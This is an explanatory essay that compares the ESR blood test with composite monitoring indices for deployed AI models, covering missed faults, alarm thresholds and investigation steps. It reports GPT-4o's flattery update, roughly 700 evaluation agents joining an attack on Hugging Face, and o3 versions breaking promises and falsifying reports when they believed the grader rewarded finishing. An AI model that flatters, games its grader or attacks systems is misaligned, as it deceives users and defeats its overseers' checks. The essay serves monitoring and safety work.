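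In a large cohort summarised in *Biomarkers in the era of targeted therapy in giant cell arteritis*, the ESR was high in 84.2% of patients with biopsy-confirmed disease, and CRP was high in 86.4%. About one in six patients therefore had a normal ESR. *Diagnostic Challenges and Modern Therapeutic Strategies in Giant Cell Arteritis* reports that 4% to 20% of biopsy-proven cases have normal inflammatory markers, with most studies finding 7% to 10%. Normal markers are more likely if the disease is at an early stage, if the inflammation is mainly in large arteries outside the head, or if the patient already takes a drug that suppresses the markers.

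The share of patients missed also depends on the limit. Hansen and colleagues quote a meta-analysis in which a limit of 20 millimetres missed about 7% of patients and a limit of 60 missed about 17%. But the lower limit also flagged two-thirds of the people who had something else.

Older studies reported much higher sensitivity. Brigden cites one from 1978 in which 99% of patients had an ESR above 30. Some of the difference may arise because doctors who expect a high ESR in this disease are less likely to order a biopsy when the reading is normal. Patients with normal readings may then never be diagnosed, which makes the test seem more sensitive than it is. Even in the Danish series, the specialists who made the final diagnosis knew the blood results. An AI operator who finds faults mainly by investigating alarms would overestimate the alarm's sensitivity for the same reason.

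Brigden advises disregarding a normal ESR when the clinical evidence for arteritis is strong, and doing a biopsy or a trial of steroids. He adds that patients can relapse while their ESR is normal.

### Blood that settles slowly anyway

The ESR can also look normal when inflammation is present. Brigden explains that in polycythaemia, an excess of red cells, the stacked cells form a less compact network. According to the gel formula given earlier, cells in blood that is 55% cells should start to sink at about 43% of the speed of cells in blood that is 45% cells. If inflammation doubled the speed, the two effects would nearly cancel and the reading would look normal. Sickle-shaped cells stack badly however much fibrinogen the blood contains. Some infections, including malaria and typhoid, may not raise the ESR in the first place.

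A doctor who knows that a patient's red cells are keeping the ESR low can order CRP instead, which doesn't depend on how cells settle. An AI index built on users' reactions can also look normal when something is wrong. If a company has a model summarize a million documents overnight and nobody reads the summaries until the end of the month, there will be no complaints or retries until then, however bad the summaries are. To detect the problem sooner, the operator would need a signal from the summaries themselves.

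### The exception: myeloma

A normal ESR is useful evidence against multiple myeloma, the cancer of antibody-producing cells. British researchers reported in 2018 on the GP records of 2,703 patients with myeloma and 12,157 people of the same age and sex without it. Among those who had blood tests in the year before diagnosis, normal results were distributed as follows:

| Normal result | With myeloma | Without myeloma | Likelihood ratio |
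|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 15% | 54% | 0.28 |
| Haemoglobin | 32% | 78% | 0.42 |
| ESR and haemoglobin | 7% | 46% | 0.16 |
| ESR, haemoglobin and calcium | 7% | 44% | 0.16 |

If the chance of myeloma is 1% before the tests, normal results for haemoglobin, calcium and the ESR reduce it to about 0.16%, or 1 in 600. The calcium test adds almost nothing to the other two, probably because calcium rises only in the last three to six months before diagnosis. Haemoglobin starts to fall about three years before diagnosis, and the ESR starts to rise about two years before.

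The ESR can detect myeloma because myeloma cells secrete large amounts of antibody, which makes red cells stack even without an acute-phase response. CRP depends on that response, and a normal CRP barely lowered the probability of myeloma (likelihood ratio 0.87).

The exception has limits. Studies that compare known patients with other people tend to overstate a test's accuracy. More than half of the tested people without myeloma also had at least one abnormal result, so the combination could not reassure them. Much of the reassurance it does give comes from myeloma's rarity. *Development and Internal Validation of a Risk Prediction Model to Identify Myeloma* reports that a GP sees a new case only once every 8 to 10 years. For cancer in general, a normal result is a poor guide. Medcast's *Time to rationalise our use of inflammatory markers*, a GP's commentary on the UK cohort, reports that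 11 of the 21 cancers per 1,000 people tested occurred in patients with normal markers.

A normal reading on an AI index could likewise be good evidence against a fault that strongly and directly affects one of its signals. For example, a bug that makes a tenth of all requests fail must also lower the completion rate. But a normal reading shouldn't reassure an operator about faults whose effect on the index nobody has measured.

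### Rare faults vanish in an average

Suppose a fault lowers the success rate from 80% to 40% in 0.25% of sessions, about the upper limit that OpenAI gave for the Codex bug that switched languages mid-sentence. The overall success rate then falls by 0.0025 × 40, or 0.1 percentage points.

The number of sessions needed to detect a fall of $\delta$ between two periods is about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

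in each period, where $p$ is the usual success rate. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fault, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. With $p$ at 0.8 and $\delta$ at 0.001, $n$ comes to about two million. If the fault affected a tenth as many sessions, the operator would need a hundred times as many, or 200 million in each period.

A large company may have two million sessions to score, but the calculation assumes that nothing else changes. In Anthropic's January data, Claude rated its work as successful more often in personal conversations than in software work. If 0.6% of the traffic moved from personal conversations to software work, the average would fall by the same 0.1 points. More data would not solve the problem, because no operator can measure the usage mix or the success rate of each task accurately enough to rule out errors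 of that size.

Dividing the traffic into groups helps if the fault coincides with one of them. If all the affected sessions ran on one type of server, about 18 sessions from that type in each period would be enough to detect the fall from 80% to 40%. An operator who searched 1,000 groups would need a stricter limit to avoid false alarms, and therefore about 65 sessions per group. The total would be 65,000 sessions in each period, still far fewer than two million. But a bug that affects sessions at random lowers the figure equally in every group, so no way of dividing the traffic will reveal it.

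### Faults that improve the number

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

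The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes the ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI's prepared tests generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare it with the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It released the update because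 the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The composite alarm defined at the start would probably have done no better before the launch. Flattered users have less reason to complain or retry, so the index would have fallen, and the alarm goes off only when the index rises. An operator could also investigate unexplained improvements, which would be sensible after an update that nobody expected to make much difference. But most updates are supposed to be improvements, and real improvements would set off the same alarm.

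Broad signals did help after the launch. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday. OpenAI doesn't say which signals were decisive. The contrast may arise because a single flattering answer is pleasant to read, while users notice the pattern only after many answers or when they compare answers with each other. If so, ratings of single answers would look good even as general complaints increased.

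The testers' doubts were much vaguer than the symptoms that justify ignoring a normal ESR, and a company can't cancel every launch that feels slightly off to somebody. But it can spend a few days turning the doubt into a specific test, which is far easier than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of users.

### Severe harm outside typical behaviour

In July 2026, about 700 of the tens of thousands of AI agents that OpenAI had launched in an internal evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

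An average is the wrong tool for detecting rare, severe harm. If an operator scores each of 100,000 sessions between 0 and 1, a single session can change the average by at most 0.00001, whether the model gave a wrong recipe or broke into another company's servers. If the operator weighted severe acts heavily enough for one to change the average noticeably, the index would become a count of those acts, and every mistaken report of one would set off the alarm. It is simpler to count severe acts separately and investigate each one.

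If an operator checks $n$ sessions and finds no severe act, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding none. For example, if the operator finds none in 100,000 sessions, the true rate could still be 3 per 100,000, which would be 300 severe acts a week in a service with ten million weekly sessions.

### When the number becomes a target

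In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. Good ratings in the tests were therefore partly a result of training for good ratings, which made them weaker evidence that the model had improved.

Choosing between versions can have the same effect without any training on the index. Suppose a candidate's apparent improvement $I$ is the sum of a real improvement in quality, $Q$, and an error, $E$, such as the extra approval that flattery earns. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, then on average

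$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid I] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,I$$

If quality ($Q$) and error vary equally, on average half of any apparent improvement is false. A company that tests 20 candidates and releases the one with the best index would see an average improvement of 2.6 standard deviations of $Q$, but the real improvement would average 1.3.

Doctors face a related problem with tocilizumab, a drug for giant cell arteritis. It blocks interleukin-6, which triggers the acute-phase response, so it lowers both the ESR and CRP even if an artery is still inflamed. *Tocilizumab for relapsing and remitting giant cell arteritis* suggests that the markers may be more useful for diagnosis and for judging the first steroid treatment than for monitoring patients on this drug. Because tocilizumab also treats the disease, a low reading could mean that the inflammation has subsided or only that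 the drug has suppressed the markers.

A model can also learn to satisfy whatever process scores it. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves the same as one that pursues the developer's goal, so better scores on the same tests can't distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run.

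The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described only these preferences, so that the model had no example of dishonest behaviour to imitate.

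Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, in a programming task that it could complete only by using the tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader changed the odds that it broke a promise about twofold in the early version and 68-fold in the late one. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

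Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version followed the grader more than the early one. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the late version had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two.

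All the o3 evidence comes from one training run without safety training, and most of it from short programming tasks. It shows that this can happen, but not how common it is in released models. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. A null result would be hard to interpret because the researchers had to adjust the documents and the training repeatedly before the method worked reliably.

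The study did not involve a weekly index, but it matters for one because some signals, such as code tests, come from graded tasks. A model like the late version could score well on those and behave differently on tasks that don't appear to be graded. Operators can reduce this problem by keeping some signals out of both training and the choice of versions. They can't eliminate it, because companies train models to satisfy users, and satisfied users complain and retry less.

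### Faults that need their own tests

To detect rare faults with a recognisable symptom, operators need to count that symptom. If answers normally switch language by mistake in 0.01% of sessions and a bug adds 0.25 percentage points, an operator who checks 2,000 sessions should expect about five such answers instead of 0.2. Detecting the bug from the average would require a thousand times as many sessions. Counting also works for deleted files and garbled text.

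Detecting flattery and confident errors requires tests that don't depend on users' approval. To test for flattery, an operator can show a model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a competitor's, and compare its assessments. To test for confident errors, the operator can ask questions with known answers, including some where the wrong answer is more appealing.

For severe acts, such as breaking into other systems or disabling a monitor, the operator has to check what agents did in each session. When such acts are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If 10 sessions in a million involve a severe act, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag nine of them, along with about 1,000 harmless sessions. That many sessions are worth reviewing to find nine severe acts, but not to find minor faults such as clumsy summaries.

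To detect good behaviour that depends on grading, developers need a test that changes what the model believes about the grader, as in the o3 experiments. They also need tests that they never use in training. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add flattery tests to its launch process. If it also trained its models to pass those tests, it would need new tests to find out whether the flattery had stopped.

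## What should be done after an alarm that names no cause?

After a composite alarm, engineers know that something may be wrong but still have to find out what. Doctors have the same problem when a patient with no obvious illness has a raised ESR. They usually look for simple explanations, order a few cheap tests and then repeat the ESR.

### Simple checks, then a repeat

According to Brigden, if a disease explains a raised ESR, the doctor will usually recognise it from the patient's history, a physical examination and routine blood tests. Most rises that remain unexplained are short-lived, so he advises doctors to repeat the test after several months instead of starting an expensive search. He also sees little point in looking for a hidden cancer, because a cancer that raises the ESR has usually spread widely already.

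Watson and colleagues (2012) describe a hypothetical 72-year-old man who has felt vaguely unwell for three weeks, with a mild headache and a painful knee. His ESR is 35 and his other blood tests are normal. The GP sees him again and finds nothing, and he recovers within two weeks without treatment. The second appointment was still worthwhile, because a headache at that age can be a sign of temporal arteritis.

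Local guidance in England still follows this order. *Raised erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) or plasma viscosity (PV)* (2026), which covers North Yorkshire, starts with a full history and examination. If these explain nothing, the GP orders blood tests for myeloma and chooses any further tests based on the patient's history. BNSSG, the NHS body for the Bristol area, is stricter about ordering the test at all. Its *Inflammatory Marker Testing* tells GPs that the markers cannot rule out disease. If a GP finds no source for a raised result, BNSSG advises repeating the test.

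Watson, Salisbury and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive value of inflammatory markers for cancer diagnosis in primary care*, measured how much a repeat adds. Among British patients with a raised marker, 13,873 had a second test within 90 days. The table shows how many had a cancer diagnosis within a year:

| Second reading | ESR | CRP |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the first | 5.04% | 6.86% |
| Lower, but still raised | 3.55% | 4.35% |
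| Normal | 2.49% | 1.98% |

Patients whose ESR returned to normal had half the risk of those whose ESR had risen further, but still had a higher risk than the 1.50% among patients whose markers were normal on the first test.

For older patients, several months may be too long to wait. British guidelines recommend urgent investigation when the risk of cancer exceeds 3%, and after one raised marker the risk was 6.4% in men over 50 and 4.2% in women over 60. However, these patients' GPs had some reason to order a test, while Brigden's advice is partly about people with no symptoms.

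### How many patients prove to be ill?

The answer depends mostly on which patients the researchers follow. None of the Swedish women with a raised ESR and no symptoms developed cancer. *Persistent grossly elevated erythrocyte sedimentation rate in elderly people* (Stevens, Tallis and Hollis, 1995) followed 401 patients over 65 whose ESR was above 50. After a year, only 1 in 20 had no diagnosis. Excluding patients whose ESR had soon fallen, the death rate was almost five times the expected rate. Many of these high readings probably had a known cause from the start, since the group included people with rheumatoid arthritis.

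Béra, Jamilloux and colleagues (2021), in *Inflammation of Unknown Origin*, looked at harder cases. Their 57 patients in Lyon had raised markers on at least three occasions, and doctors had found no cause after three outpatient visits or three days in hospital. Further tests led to a diagnosis in 26 of them, including ten with cancer. Some tests were much more useful than others:

| Test | Patients tested | Patients in whom it helped |
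|---|---|---|
| PET/CT, a scan that shows unusually active tissue | 42 | 12 |
| Biopsy of the temporal artery | 23 | 5 |
| Bone marrow sample | 19 | 3 |
| Gastroscopy | 35 | 0 |
| Colonoscopy | 30 | 0 |

In five of the 12 patients whom PET/CT helped, an earlier ordinary scan had already shown the abnormality, but doctors had not recognized its significance.

Doctors treated 17 of the 31 undiagnosed patients, mostly with steroids or antibiotics. Five of the 17 recovered, compared with three of the 14 untreated patients. One death was related to the treatment. The groups are too small to show whether treatment helped.

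Some health services, including those in Denmark and England, send patients with vague but worrying symptoms to a clinic that can arrange many tests quickly. In both countries, GPs first order a standard set of tests. *Unintentional weight loss* reports on 2,677 patients assessed at a similar clinic in Barcelona after losing weight without trying. Doctors found cancer in 33%, another physical disease in 37% and a psychosocial cause in 16%. Cancer was about nine times as common in these patients as in British patients with a raised marker, so weight loss and a doctor's decision to refer seem to select ill patients far better than the marker does.

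The Barcelona doctors found no cause within six months in the other 375 patients, and followed them for up to five and a half years. Nineteen turned out to have cancer, all within 28 months of their first visit, and 14 of them were diagnosed only at autopsy. The doctors recommend regular check-ups, for example once a year, for patients whose weight loss remains unexplained.

Follow-up can also confirm what doctors already suspect. *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients With Classic Fever of Unknown Origin* describes 396 patients who left a Beijing hospital without a definitive diagnosis. Later, 73% received one, and the diagnoses at discharge and follow-up agreed in 93% of cases.

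### An order of work for operators

An operator can also start with quick checks that often reveal the cause. The examples in this table come from investigations and trackers described earlier.

| Step | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the rise | Scores a fresh sample of conversations | AI Stupid Level retracted 446 alarms raised without a check for chance |
| 2. Check the measurement | Scores an old week again with the current software | The same site had cut off long answers, so correct ones could look like failures |
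| 3. Check usage | Compares tasks, users and session lengths with the baseline period | A growing share of Codex sessions needed summarising |
| 4. Split the number | Compares versions, hardware, regions and tasks | OpenAI found slight problems on some older machines |
| 5. Review changes | Lists everything that changed around the time of the rise | Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes |
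| 6. Undo changes | Rolls back a version or removes parts of it | Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time |
| 7. Search without a suspect | Asks engineers to think of causes and test them | OpenAI gave a group of engineers a week to do this for Codex |

To confirm a raised ESR, a doctor waits weeks or months before repeating the test, because the ESR changes slowly. An operator confirming a rise in a model's readings can score thousands of new conversations the same day. A second sample from the same week shows whether the first was high by chance, but finding out whether the problem has lasted takes a sample from a later week. The readings that set off the alarm can't count as confirmation, because a run of high readings due to chance would have set it off too.

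The measurement should be checked, because an error in it can cause a false alarm. An ESR can be misleading if the blood reaches the laboratory more than four hours after collection. Similarly, a fault in the software that computes an AI index can make the index misleading. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* lists missing values, wrong formats and bugs in the data pipeline among the causes of bad predictions, and the same errors could raise the index while the model works normally.

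**Checking usage.** A change in usage doesn't close the case, because it can expose a real weakness, as longer sessions did in Codex.

Engineers can look for the cause by splitting the alarm's number by group. If they compare 40 groups and flag any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, they should expect two false leads, so they need to test each flagged group again on new data.

A company that rents a model from another company may be unable to review changes to it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* warns that a hospital may not know when a vendor has updated a model's weights. The hospital can still rerun stored prompts to see whether the answers have changed.

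Engineers can look for the cause by undoing changes. If one of 16 successive changes caused the fault, removing them one at a time could take 16 tests. Testing the version halfway through the sequence, then halving the remaining range each time, takes four. This works less well when several faults overlap, as they did in Claude Code, because removing one leaves the others in place. In that case, engineers can return to the last version that worked and add the changes back.

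The operator's best response is to give the old version to a random half of users and compare the two halves, because complaints often continue after a repair. If the possible harm is serious, the operator should first roll back for everyone, keep a copy of the faulty version, and investigate afterwards.

The scans in Lyon are a good reason to reread old evidence before collecting more. The Codex team, for example, already had reports of slow tasks that may have come from the library fault it missed. A search with no suspected cause also needs a time limit. If it finds no cause, the operator should record the alarm as unexplained and check again later, as the Barcelona clinic did with its patients.

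### When is an investigation worth the cost?

Suppose that 15% of an operator's alarms are real, the same share as for raised markers in the UK cohort of Watson and colleagues, and that each investigation takes one team a week. The team then spends about 6.7 weeks for each real fault. If $p$ is the share of alarms that are real, $C$ the cost of an investigation and $V$ the value of finding a fault, investigating every alarm pays when

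$$V > \frac{C}{p}$$

$V$ should include only the benefit the alarm adds. If complaints would have revealed the fault a week later anyway, $V$ is the harm avoided in that week.

The formula also assumes that engineers always find the cause. If they found it for only 46% of real faults, the share of patients diagnosed in Lyon, finding a cause would have to be worth more than 14.5 team-weeks to justify the search.

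Quick checks considerably reduce the time spent per real fault. Suppose confirming an alarm takes a tenth of a team-week, and 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones pass the check. Of 100 alarms, 13.5 real and 8.5 false ones remain on average. The team spends 10 weeks on confirmation and 22 on investigation, or about 2.4 weeks for each real fault. The time saved would probably be smaller in practice, because a broken classifier or a shift in usage would give the same misleading result on fresh data.

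The more harm a fault could do, the lower the limit should be. An investigation pays when the chance of a real fault exceeds $C/V$. Suppose that 2% of weeks have a fault and that the standardised weekly score $z$ averages 0 in healthy weeks and 2 in faulty ones. By Bayes' rule, the operator should investigate when

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\,e^{2z-2} > \frac{C/V}{1-C/V}$$

With $C$ at one team-week, this gives the following limits:

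| Value of finding the fault | Chance of a fault that justifies investigating | Limit on the weekly score | False alarms | Faults caught in a single week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 team-weeks | 50% | 2.9 | One in 12 years | 17% |
| 6.7 team-weeks | 15% | 2.1 | One a year | 47% |
| 50 team-weeks | 2% | 1.0 | Eight a year | 84% |

An alarm that doesn't identify the cause of a fault can't show how serious the fault is, so the operator has to set the limit according to what people use the model for. A model that helps doctors choose drugs should have a lower limit than one that writes advertisements.

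### Will engineers ignore the alarm?

Busy engineers may stop responding to an alarm that never identifies the problem. Alarm fatigue is well known in hospitals, where bedside monitors go off so often without good reason that staff may respond more slowly. Slightly raised blood markers can have a similar effect. In the interviews by Watson and colleagues, one GP said she felt "besieged" by plasma viscosity results that she didn't know what to do with.

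This is only indirect evidence about AI operators. A weekly index would go off far less often than a bedside monitor, so the share of alarms that are false matters more than the total number. If 15% of alarms are real, there is a 44% chance that the first five will all be false. After five false alarms, engineers could reasonably conclude that the index doesn't work.

An operator can reduce the problem by setting a different response for each level of alarm. At the lowest level, software automatically scores a fresh sample. If the rise persists, a named engineer has two days to work through steps 2 to 5. A team leaves its other work only if the rise remains unexplained or the reading is very high. The ESR gives some support for treating very high readings differently, since a reading of 100 or more is much stronger evidence of disease than a mild rise.

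The levels won't help if nobody knows what each one requires. Some clinicians in the interviews stressed that a doctor should decide how to act on a result before ordering the test. Operators should likewise write down these requirements before the first alarm, when nobody has an interest in calling it harmless.

### What operators lack

Some operators don't seem to have a plan for responding to an alarm. For NIST AI 800-4, the American report on monitoring published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was when a monitor detected an anomaly. Others asked for agreed thresholds that would trigger a review. The remarks are anonymous and the report doesn't count how many organisations have each problem, so it is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how common the problems are.

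Participants also described difficulty with logging across distributed infrastructure. This would make it harder to split the index by hardware type, because engineers would have to match each conversation to the machine that handled it. The problem is worse when several companies are involved, because an investigation may need records from each. The developer may know what changed in the weights, the hosting company may know which machines ran them, and the company that deploys the model may know which prompts it used.

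It is also often unclear who should act. Participants asked who was responsible for monitoring, who should fix incidents, and who could act on a finding. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends that hospital leaders decide in advance who must diagnose the root cause and give those people a set of methods for doing so. This is sensible for any operator, but a hospital employee can't diagnose a fault in a vendor's servers without the vendor's help, so the contract would need to require the vendor to share its change records and hardware data after a confirmed alarm.

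### Privacy against diagnosis

Reading the conversations in which a fault occurred helps engineers diagnose it, but those conversations may contain medical details or business secrets. In 2025, privacy rules limited Anthropic's engineers' access to conversations while they looked for the serving bugs. Rao and colleagues write that the law may also require users' consent before companies share logs with each other, and that contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem, because timestamps and details of what an AI agent did can still identify its user.

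Restricting access to data can make an investigation fail. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. Training data differs from users' conversations, but engineers who see only totals from those conversations could have the same difficulty.

Working in the order above limits the conflict, because most of the early steps need only scores, counts and records of changes. Software can score the fresh sample without showing the conversations to anyone. In the last step, engineers may need to read some conversations, and they can start with those that users submitted as feedback. This sample is biased because satisfied users seldom report anything, but it can still show what a fault looks like.

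If a slow alarm comes ten weeks after a fault began and the operator deletes conversations after 30 days, nobody can examine the traffic from before the fault or from its first weeks. Keeping every conversation for longer would put more private data at risk. The operator can instead keep weekly totals for each version, machine type and task, along with working copies of old versions and a set of test prompts that contain no user data. Engineers could then work out when the change happened and reproduce many faults, though probably not one that appears only in long private conversations.
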